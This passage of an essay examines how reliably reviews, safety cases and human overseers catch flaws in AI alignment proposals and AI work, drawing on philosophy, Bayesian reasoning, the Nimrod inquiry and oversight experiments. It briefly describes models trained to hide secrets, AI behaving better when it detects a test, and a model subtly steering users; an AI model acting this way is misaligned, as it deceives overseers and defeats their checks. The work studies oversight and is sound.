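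Other researchers are looking for methods that work in practice, even if someone can describe a case where they would fail. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. An AI auditor then tried to discover the secret. According to MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, the best techniques involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue it. Techniques that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. The researchers could score the auditor because they had planted the secrets, whereas nobody would know the answer in the case of the diamond.

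*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how well each answer was evaluated, and then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator would judge the answer. ARC discussed a similar idea in its earlier prize results and objected that the model might learn to predict the evaluators who produced the training data, and behave badly when asked about an evaluator who could not have produced that data. This counterexample shows that the proposal could fail, but not that it would fail with real models.

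### Counterexamples in philosophy

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that the game of builder and breaker is partly the ordinary method of analytic philosophy. In the method of cases, one philosopher proposes a theory, and another describes a case in which the theory gives the wrong verdict. Like Chisholm's particularists, philosophers who use this method trust their judgement of the case more than they trust the theory.

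The most famous example concerns the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge* (1963), Edmund Gettier describes Smith, who has applied for the same job as Jones. Smith has good evidence that Jones will get the job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but Gettier thinks it is clear that Smith doesn't know it.

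Philosophers responded much as a builder would. Some argued that Smith wasn't justified after all, because he had reasoned from a false belief. Others added a condition to the theory that knowledge must not depend on a falsehood. A later case describes a driver who passes through a district full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. The driver doesn't seem to reason from any false belief, but many philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn.

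Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and epistemic intuitions*, challenged the verdicts themselves. They surveyed students at Rutgers University, according to a Harvard course handout, *Experimental Challenges to Intuition, Pt. 1* (2007). In one question, Bob believes that Jill drives an American car because she has owned a Buick for years. He doesn't know that somebody has stolen the Buick and that she has replaced it with another American car. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it, and their answers differed with their ethnic background. Weinberg and colleagues wanted to shift the burden of argument to philosophers who rely on intuitions without checking whether other people share them, but did not claim to have refuted the method of cases.

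That result has not held up well. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, in which Kim and Yuan (2015) found no evidence of a cultural difference. The wider dispute continues. The philosopher Joshua Knobe has argued that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich reply by listing 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report demographic differences. They worry that philosophers will mistake the intuitions of educated, wealthy Westerners for those of humanity. Their list shows that differences exist, but it can't show how common or large they are in general, because it includes only studies that found them.

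Some critics doubt intuitions even where people agree. According to Talbot, Robert Cummins thinks intuitions are useless as evidence, partly because their accuracy is in doubt, and Hilary Kornblith thinks people can learn only about their own concepts from them. George Bealer and Laurence BonJour reply that philosophy can't do without intuitions.

### Which criticisms apply to failure stories

Disagreement about verdicts is less of a problem for failure stories than for Gettier's cases, because ARC's rules require an unambiguously wrong answer. People of any background would presumably agree that a diamond in a thief's bag is not in the vault. They might disagree about whether an AI that changed people's values by persuading them had manipulated them, but ARC deliberately avoids such stories.

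People are more likely to disagree about whether the events in a failure story could happen. A man could clearly have ten coins in his pocket without knowing it, but it is much less obvious that a neural network could learn to be a human simulator. A researcher's view may depend on their training and on which stories they heard first, much as question order influenced the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment.

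Kornblith's criticism is also more serious here. Even if intuitions about Smith only reveal people's concept of knowledge, a philosopher studying that concept can still use them. But intuitions about neural networks are poor evidence of what a network would do if they only reflect what researchers find easy to imagine. Christiano expects failure stories to sound strange once they become detailed, and people may be especially bad at judging strange cases.

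Researchers can check a failure story, though, by looking for inconsistencies, as Christiano did with the simulated atoms, or by trying to prove that the failure is possible, as Friedl and colleagues did. They can also train a model and see what it learns. But an encouraging result can't refute a worst-case story, because some future model might still behave differently.

A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* thinks the method is misleading because researchers who keep assuming that each speculative danger is real may abandon simple approaches that would have worked and end up with contorted ones. For example, an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond might come to want diamonds, or it might come to want whatever its training rewards. The commenter suspects that the outcome depends on details of the training, and would rather study those details than conclude that the whole approach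 is hopeless.

The post's author replies that the builder is free to make this argument, and that researchers should return to rejected ideas when the alternatives look worse. The post also describes a version of the game in which the builder claims only that a proposal will probably work. The breaker then can't win with one improbable story, but several together may be enough. For example, ten independent stories, each with a 2% chance of happening, would give the proposal about an 18% chance of failing.

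The commenter seems right that a failure story is a weak reason to give up on an approach if an affordable experiment could test whether the failure happens. Christiano himself recommended doing theoretical and practical work in parallel, partly because he thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming.

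## Approval compared with failure to find a flaw

People sometimes search hard for a counterexample to an alignment proposal and don't find one. The person who posted *Fake alignment solutions*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, imagines a complicated proposal that several well-known AI thinkers study for a very long time without finding a flaw. A weak AI also starts behaving well when the proposal is tested on it. The poster would still be afraid to use the proposal on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because it might contain a flaw too subtle for anyone to spot. They suspect that for every true solution there are "dozens of fake ones".

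A commenter pointed out that experts who notice no flaws in a proposal might approve of it, or might only have failed to find a case in which it goes wrong. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher named in the question, replied that "can't see how it fails" is too low a bar. He wanted, at a minimum, a compelling positive case that the proposal works, and also a compelling case that people could probably recover from the failure if they had missed something crucial.

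### Four verdicts

Suppose a committee of three considers a proposal, and the minutes record "no objections". One member never opened the file. Another spent a month looking for flaws and found none. The third approves of the proposal because he followed the argument and thinks it explains why the method would work. "No objections" covers all three cases, and the proposal could have a flaw in any of them.

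People can approve of a method without looking for flaws, perhaps because they trust its author. They can also look for a long time, find none, and still not approve because they don't understand why the method should work. Christiano hoped to have both a convincing argument for his strategy and a long search for flaws that found none.

### The chance that a proposal is sound

How much a clean review is worth depends on two numbers. One is p, the chance that the proposal was sound before anyone reviewed it. The other is the detection probability d, the chance that the review would find a flaw if there were one. Assume for simplicity that reviewers never raise a false objection to a sound proposal. Sound proposals then always survive the review, and flawed ones survive with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' theorem,

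P(sound | no flaw found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If "dozens" means 24, there is one sound proposal in every 25, so p is 4%. The table shows what happens to a batch of 25 proposals under reviews of different quality.

| Detection probability | Flawed proposals that survive, out of 24 | Chance that a surviving proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 24 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 29% |
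| 0.99 | 0.24 | 81% |
| 0.998 | 0.05 | 95% |

If a review catches nine flaws in ten, a proposal that survives it is still more likely to be flawed than sound. Real reviews can be much worse. Wu's participants noticed only 9% of the swapped answers, and if a review caught flaws at that rate, a surviving proposal would have about a 4% chance of being sound, hardly better than with no review. False objections would lower these chances further. If reviewers who caught 99% of flaws also rejected half of all sound proposals, a survivor's chance of being sound would fall from 81% to 68%.

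A single reviewer who catches 998 of every 1,000 flaws would be hard to find, but several weaker reviewers might do as well together. If each of ten reviewers independently catches half of all flaws, the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. A proposal in which none of them finds a flaw therefore has a 98% chance of being sound.

Suppose instead that half of all flaws are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because they all learned the subject from the same papers. Twelve of the 24 flawed proposals then pass every reviewer, so a proposal that passes has a one in 13, or 8%, chance of being sound. Each reviewer could still have caught half of all flaws, as before. A developer who knew only the reviewers' individual records couldn't tell whether a proposal that passed had a 98% or an 8% chance of being sound.

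Even a small shared blind spot limits what extra reviewers can do. If 1% of flaws were invisible to everyone, no number of reviewers could raise the chance above 81%. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that reliably distinguishes real solutions from fake ones. Shared blind spots may be part of the reason, since adding people doesn't help if everyone in the field lacks the same knowledge.

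In the table, one in 25 is the share of proposals that are sound before review. The questioner seems to have meant the share after review, because they describe a fake as having a flaw that even the brightest people can't spot. On that reading, a proposal that nobody can fault has a 4% chance of being sound, and more review by the same people won't improve it. This assumption is much more pessimistic. If reviewers catch 99% of flaws and 24 fakes still remain for every sound proposal, there must have been about 2,400 flawed proposals for every sound one before review.

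The two readings can lead to different strategies. A commenter who took the ratio as applying after review compared relying on an endorsed proposal with first making people more intelligent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody comes up with a proposal the experts endorse. If only about one endorsed proposal in 25 is sound, enhancing human intelligence is the better strategy if its chance of success is above about 2%. If the ratio applies before review and the experts catch 99% of flaws, enhancing intelligence needs a chance of more than 40% to be the better strategy.

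The commenter also asked how anyone could estimate the number of flaws that nobody can notice. The proposal's history might offer a clue. If researchers found mistakes in every draft, including the last, and those mistakes became less and less intuitive, there are probably more to find. The commenter also asked why the questioner had assumed that a solution must be complicated, since people overlook more mistakes in complicated proposals.

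Wentworth thought it mattered how people had found the proposal. A superintelligence could find a plan that fooled him, but he was unsure whether such a plan would turn up early in an ordinary search, when nothing was trying to fool him. He expected that to become less likely as alignment theory improves. So reviewers should be more suspicious of proposals from an AI that has learned what they approve of than of proposals from people. They could catch 99% of people's honest mistakes and still catch far fewer of the flaws in that AI's proposals.

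### Severe tests

The formula needs a value for p, and for a new kind of alignment proposal any value is largely a guess. The philosopher Karl Popper thought people should stop discussing how probable a hypothesis is and assess what tests it has withstood. He called a hypothesis corroborated if it had passed severe tests. But according to Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025), he never adequately worked out what makes a test severe.

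Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that data support a claim if they agree with it and the claim would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. Mayo (2004) applies this to errors: if a test finds no error, that is a good indication that there is none when the test would very probably have detected one. So reviewers' failure to find a flaw in an alignment proposal is a good indication that it has none only if their review would very probably have found one. Sincere effort isn't enough, because a reviewer could spend a year looking for flaws with a method that was never likely to find any.

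A claim can be severely tested without being very probable. In the example with 24 flawed proposals for every sound one, a review that catches 99% of flaws is a severe test, but a proposal that passes still has a 19% chance of being flawed. A claim can also be probable without having been tested. Most people would bet that a coin from their pocket is roughly fair, though they have never tossed it enough times to check.

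A reviewer who prefers one proposal to another because the other has an obvious flaw has learned little about whether the preferred one is sound. Mayo makes a similar criticism of some Bayesian tests, which compare hypotheses using a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Mayo takes an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend such tests. A single white swan rules out the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the Bayes factor in favour of the rival hypothesis, that 90% of swans are white, is infinite. But the swan hardly tests that rival, because a white swan would also be unsurprising if 30% of swans were white.

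When the choice is between sound and flawed, a Bayes factor and Mayo's severity favour the same conclusion. If a review detects a flaw with probability d, a clean review is 1/(1 − d) times as probable for a sound proposal as for a flawed one, so d = 0.99 gives a Bayes factor of 100. The two approaches disagree about whether the testing plan matters once the results are in. Suppose two teams run 100 tests each and get identical results, but one planned to run 100 and the other planned to stop as soon as the results looked good. The Bayes factor is the same for both teams. Mayo thinks the second team's evidence is weaker, because its plan gave it more chances to get a good result by luck.

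*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* argues that to apply Mayo's approach, people have to know all the alternative hypotheses in advance. For an alignment proposal, this would mean knowing every way it could fail. The Bayesian formula has the same problem, since d is an average over all the flaws a proposal might have, including those nobody has imagined. A reviewer who claims to catch 99% of flaws is therefore making a claim about the unimagined ones too. A commenter on the LessWrong thread suggested that people might sometimes notice that a subject is bounded, with nothing beyond what they have already written down, but described this as an intuition they couldn't elaborate.

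### Testing without a failure

When people can run a system many times, they can use a run of tests without failures to set an upper limit on its failure rate. If the system fails in a fraction q of tests, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once q is more than about 3/n. So after 300 tests without a failure, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In Mayo's terms, the tests are a fairly severe check on the claim that the rate is below 3/n, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time.

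A clean record is weak evidence about rare failures. Under the rule, developers would need about three billion clean tests to conclude that a model behaves catastrophically less than once in a billion uses.

It also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that somebody would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial checked for side effects, how many patients it followed, and for how long. If people notice only half of a system's failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, and 300 clean tests show only that the rate is below about 2%. If the system behaves better whenever it detects a test, a clean record may be almost no evidence of how it behaves in use.

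The limit of 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators tell companies to use this limit for some side effects that patients reported after a drug went on sale but that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. For a trial with 100 patients, the limit is 3% even if the true rate is one in a million.

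### Safety cases and lists of doubts

In aviation, railways and nuclear power, developers often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The burden of proof is on the developers, so they can't just point out that nobody has found a problem. But a good safety case also includes a search for problems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence in a safety case by whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, how well it stands up to challenges, and what risks remain.

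AISI's alignment team is trying to write safety cases for AI. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau describes one based on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. The main claim is that a model is safe to use on a certain range of problems. This claim depends on a theoretical claim, that the debaters will be honest once neither can do better by changing strategy, and an empirical claim, that training has brought them to that point. Pfau doesn't want to rely on testing alone, because it is hard to cover every case in advance, and expects a full proof of a model's behaviour to be very difficult.

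Pfau also worries about a model whose answers all look and are reasonable, but which systematically steers users away from a line of research it knows about. People who reviewed its answers one at a time would have a close to zero probability of detecting this flaw, however many they read.

The most common objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, whose criticisms *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises, argues that people who write safety cases look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already reached. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, adds that reviewers share this bias, and favours prescriptive rules based on past experience over safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even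 impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some other objections, such as the claim that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but accept that this one is credible.

Eliminative argumentation tries to counter the bias by starting from reasons for doubt. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) traces the idea to Francis Bacon. On this approach, people are justified in believing a claim only to the extent that they have removed the reasons for doubting it, which philosophers call defeaters. Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the conclusion, such as Tweety being a penguin. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, for instance by showing that Tweety is really a bat. An undercutting defeater shows that the conclusion doesn't follow even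 if the evidence is true, since Tweety might belong to a species that flies but be too young to fly.

Goodenough and colleagues apply this to a medical device whose users type in settings on a keypad. The developers want to show that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Experts have reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs from trials show no user errors. But the design might have changed since the review, or the review might have been deficient. The logs might be inaccurate, the trials might have been too few, and the users or the conditions might have been unusual. The developers have removed four of these six doubts, leaving those about the users and the conditions, so Goodenough and colleagues give their confidence as "four out of six".

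The fraction of doubts dismissed, such as four out of six, is not a probability, and a developer could raise it to nine out of eleven by listing five trivial doubts and dismissing them. Goodenough and colleagues care mainly about the doubts that remain, because people can decide whether to work on them further.

The keypad example is less convincing about the quality of the review. Goodenough and colleagues consider the doubt removed because the review followed accepted practice, but an accepted practice can miss most ambiguities. The developers would learn more by planting confusing symbols on a test keypad and counting how many the reviewers caught. Goodenough and colleagues also recognise that the developers might not have thought of every kind of design error.

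Eliminative argumentation may still help by changing what people are trying to show. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company asks engineers to argue that their own system is unsafe. If engineers tend to find evidence for whatever they set out to show, this should help them find flaws in the system.

### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a British military aircraft shows how approval can hide a weak search for flaws. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped, most likely during mid-air refuelling, and a very hot pipe ignited it. The Nimrod's safety case had been complete since 2005. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an official inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

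The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as excerpted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's account of what went wrong. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the danger of fire from the hot pipe. At the handover meetings, it gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. The ministry's team later classed the fire risk as "tolerable".

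In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had played no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

The ministry and QinetiQ had both relied on the manufacturer's impression of its own work, so the signatures of several organisations did not represent independent judgements that the aircraft was safe. BAE Systems had listed the fatal hazard but nobody had properly assessed it, so it would also have been inaccurate to say that the search had found no flaw. Eliminative argumentation recommends opening a safety case with a list of the remaining doubts, which would have made this gap much harder to miss.

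Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By the rule of three, if each year counts as one test, 30 years without such a fire show only that the chance of one is below about 10% a year. Conditions had also changed, because the aircraft were ageing, British Aerospace had fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989, and the RAF had begun to use them more heavily. There had been warnings too, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

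Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases tended to argue that a system was safe instead of examining why it might not be. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", but still describes them as invaluable when used properly. The Ministry of Defence has kept the original name. Its current guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), includes periodic reviews of each case.

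### Whether approval adds anything to a severe search

The Nimrod's safety case shows that approval is worth little without a good search for flaws. It is harder to say whether approval adds anything after one.

One view is that approval adds nothing to a failure to find a flaw. If a review would have caught any flaw and found none, the proposal is sound whether or not anybody approves of it. Any good reason to approve should also rule out some possible flaws, which makes it part of the search. For example, a proof that a training method can't produce a certain kind of deception rules out that deception, as would a search that was certain to catch it and found nothing. Goodenough and colleagues take roughly this view. They think a successful test result means nothing until people understand which doubts it removes.

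Reviewers rarely know how good their search for flaws was, so they also need positive reasons to think that a proposal works. Suppose two proposals survive a review that catches 90% of flaws. Nobody can explain why the first should work, and only one in 25 proposals of its kind is sound, so it has a 29% chance of being sound after the review. The second comes with an explanation good enough to give it a 50% chance before the review, and surviving the review raises that to 91%.

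A commenter on the LessWrong thread gives a further reason to take experts' approval seriously. The experts have probably already thought of any general worry an outsider has about hidden flaws, so if they approve anyway, they presumably have an answer to it. This is reasonable if the experts would withhold approval without an answer, but QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports.

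Someone who knew how likely a review was to catch each kind of flaw would learn nothing more from the reviewers' approval than from their failure to find a flaw. Nobody knows this about alignment proposals, so a positive case for a proposal is worth having, provided that reviewers write down their reasons. Other people can then check those reasons for mistakes, which they can't do when reviewers approve a proposal without explanation.

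Wentworth also demands a case that failure would be recoverable, which addresses what happens if the reviewers are wrong. Suppose a proposal has survived a review with a detection probability of 0.99, and so has a 19% chance of being flawed. If people could recover from nine failures in ten, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 2%. To reach the same figure by searching alone, reviewers would have to miss only about one flaw in 1,200, instead of one in 100. But the argument that people could recover might also contain a flaw, so reviewers would have to search that too.

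## How well people notice flaws in AI work

Nobody knows how likely reviewers are to catch a flaw in an alignment proposal, because nobody can count the flaws they miss. For more ordinary AI work, researchers can measure this by planting errors or using questions with known answers. In several recent studies, people missed more than half of the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

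In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct assessments. An objection was therefore useful evidence of an error, multiplying the odds of one by about 4.4. The lack of an objection was much less informative, reducing the odds by only about 38%.

### Reviewing a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people come to miss such errors. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a blatant defect in two more, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect that the check didn't catch. The instructions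 warned participants that the check covered only basic functions, so code could pass it and still be wrong.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They mostly didn't realise when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded.

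Dissanayake and colleagues use three terms to describe this mismatch. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it. The outcomes of the 71 reviews show that people can feel careful and run plenty of tests without finding and fixing the defect.

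| How the review ended | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in generic ways | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

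A generic check might be rerunning the example in the task description or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up customers' bills, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would probably not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested any of the task's specific requirements.

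Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect, and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. This doesn't show that spending longer would have led to more fixes, since fixing a defect also takes time. In the hardest task, the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on it, but only one in 12 fixed the defect. They spent less time on the billing task, an average of 6.1 minutes, but nine in 12 fixed its defect.

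Most of the signals the researchers recorded were little help in predicting when a reviewer would miss something. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successful reviews from failures. Successful reviewers spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. People's ratings of their own thoroughness also helped a little. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

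### AI help and the AI's own mistakes

One way to help reviewers is to show them an AI's assessment. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether a household robot should refuse a task because it was dangerous, and others whether an AI's message was deceptive. The study's 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements. For each question, three people answered without help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another.

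Complementarity means that people and AI do better together than either does alone, which requires them to make different mistakes. The most common answer among a committee of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to trust would therefore have scored 78.0%.

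One kind of help, called Top-N, showed raters up to three answers that Sonnet ranked as most likely, with a short argument for each. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in them, to discourage raters from deferring to it. The committees' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the questions Sonnet got right, and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong.

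These two effects nearly cancel out. Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 653 right and 347 wrong. With Top-N help, the committees answered about 48 more of the 653 correctly and about 56 fewer of the 347, a net loss of eight. However, a developer who already has Sonnet's answers benefits only when people correct its mistakes, and the committees corrected about 71 with Top-N help, down from about 127 without it.

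Raters often missed the right answer even when it was listed. On the questions about deceptive messages, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed answer picked the right one. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its arguments may have persuaded them. In one question, a user had asked about the bad effects of music on hormones and preferred a reply that ended by mentioning a film they had seen. All three unassisted raters chose that reply too. Sonnet argued that the mention of the film was out of place, and all three assisted raters chose the other reply. The film had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, which the question left out.

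In the other kind of help, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each task into smaller questions and suggested answers to those it was confident about. This raised the committees' overall accuracy to 64.5%, but on questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters were meant to handle the uncertain parts, but on one dataset Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so they mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

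Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They collected the judgements for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the people who received help may have differed from those who didn't, and the conditions may have differed in other ways too. On a set of 300 factual questions, committees were 26.3 points less accurate with Top-N help. They gave about 79 fewer correct answers, compared with a net loss of about 32 across all eight datasets. The AI helper couldn't search the web for the factual questions, while some of the unassisted raters may have done so, so poor advice or unequal access to information could explain part of the fall.

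Other studies have found similar patterns, though not always such a large loss. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which Shi and colleagues build on, people saw an AI's two best answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games. When the AI misjudged a defect, they were right 20.3% of the time with its help and 32.2% without it.

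Developers could instead leave reviewers unassisted and choose between their answer and the AI's afterwards. Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules for making this choice, mostly based on how confident the person and the AI each were. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and answer source, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better of the two sources. People and AI made different mistakes, but the researchers couldn't use the rules to tell which of them was wrong in a given case.

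### Confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether people can judge the answers of an AI that knows more than they do. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they made a guess, questioned the language model GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that GPT-3.5 was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its original answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

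Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting GPT-3.5's original answer every time. They resisted its mistakes to some extent. The conversation typically multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

In 72 conversations, GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong but the person answered correctly afterwards. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining information from its replies. Looking for contradictions would be less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

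Half of the participants also read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before the conversation, somewhat like a one-round debate. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it made people more accurate when GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs repeating.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They saw the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, a stronger model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received its suggestions about what to look up. That half got 73% of the questions right, and the others got 74%. Neither group did better than someone would have by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

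Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A long wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who verifies a few of them may start to trust the conclusion too. The second batch of participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but they also became more confident in GPT-4's mistakes.

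The right answers to the questions GPT-4 got wrong could often be found, which counts against another possible explanation, that the web misleads people on those same questions. The researchers also had ten people answer the questions without seeing any AI output, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. GPT-4 got 12 of the 48 questions wrong, so each of these two people must have answered at least half of those 12 correctly. On average, though, the ten scored only 73%, and two scored below 60%, so hiding the AI's answer is clearly not enough to make everyone a good researcher.

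Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, the reanalysis found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This suggests that people may have succeeded less by questioning the model closely than by answering from their own knowledge when they could and accepting the model's answer when they couldn't.

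That strategy can work without anyone noticing a flaw. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100, and a model is right about 70% of the time on both those 20 and the rest. If the person answers the 20 and accepts the model's answers to the other 80, they will score 76%, six points more than the model alone. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because people may also have talked for longer when a question was harder. It also found no link between conversation length and accuracy in the study's reading comprehension part.

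### Deference to automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues wrote about it in the 1990s, partly in research on aircraft cockpits. A related problem is complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that both problems affect people who oversee AI agents. They add approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They also discuss what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

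The recent AI experiments test automation bias fairly directly, because they show people AI answers that are sometimes wrong. Their results mostly fit the older research, although Shi and colleagues didn't assign people at random, and Recchia and colleagues showed an AI's answers to both groups in their main experiment. Deferring isn't always a mistake, since someone who would be right 55% of the time should usually accept the answer of a system that is right 75% of the time. Deference is a much bigger problem when the person's job is to catch the system's mistakes, because a reviewer who always defers will catch none.

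There is less evidence about complacency. When a silent defect came immediately after a blatant one, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one task with correct code in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. This would be a very fast return to complacency, but those 11 cases came from just six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after seeing a blatant one (40%) than before (39%). None of these experiments tests Bainbridge's point that operators lose skills over a long time.

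### Rare flaws

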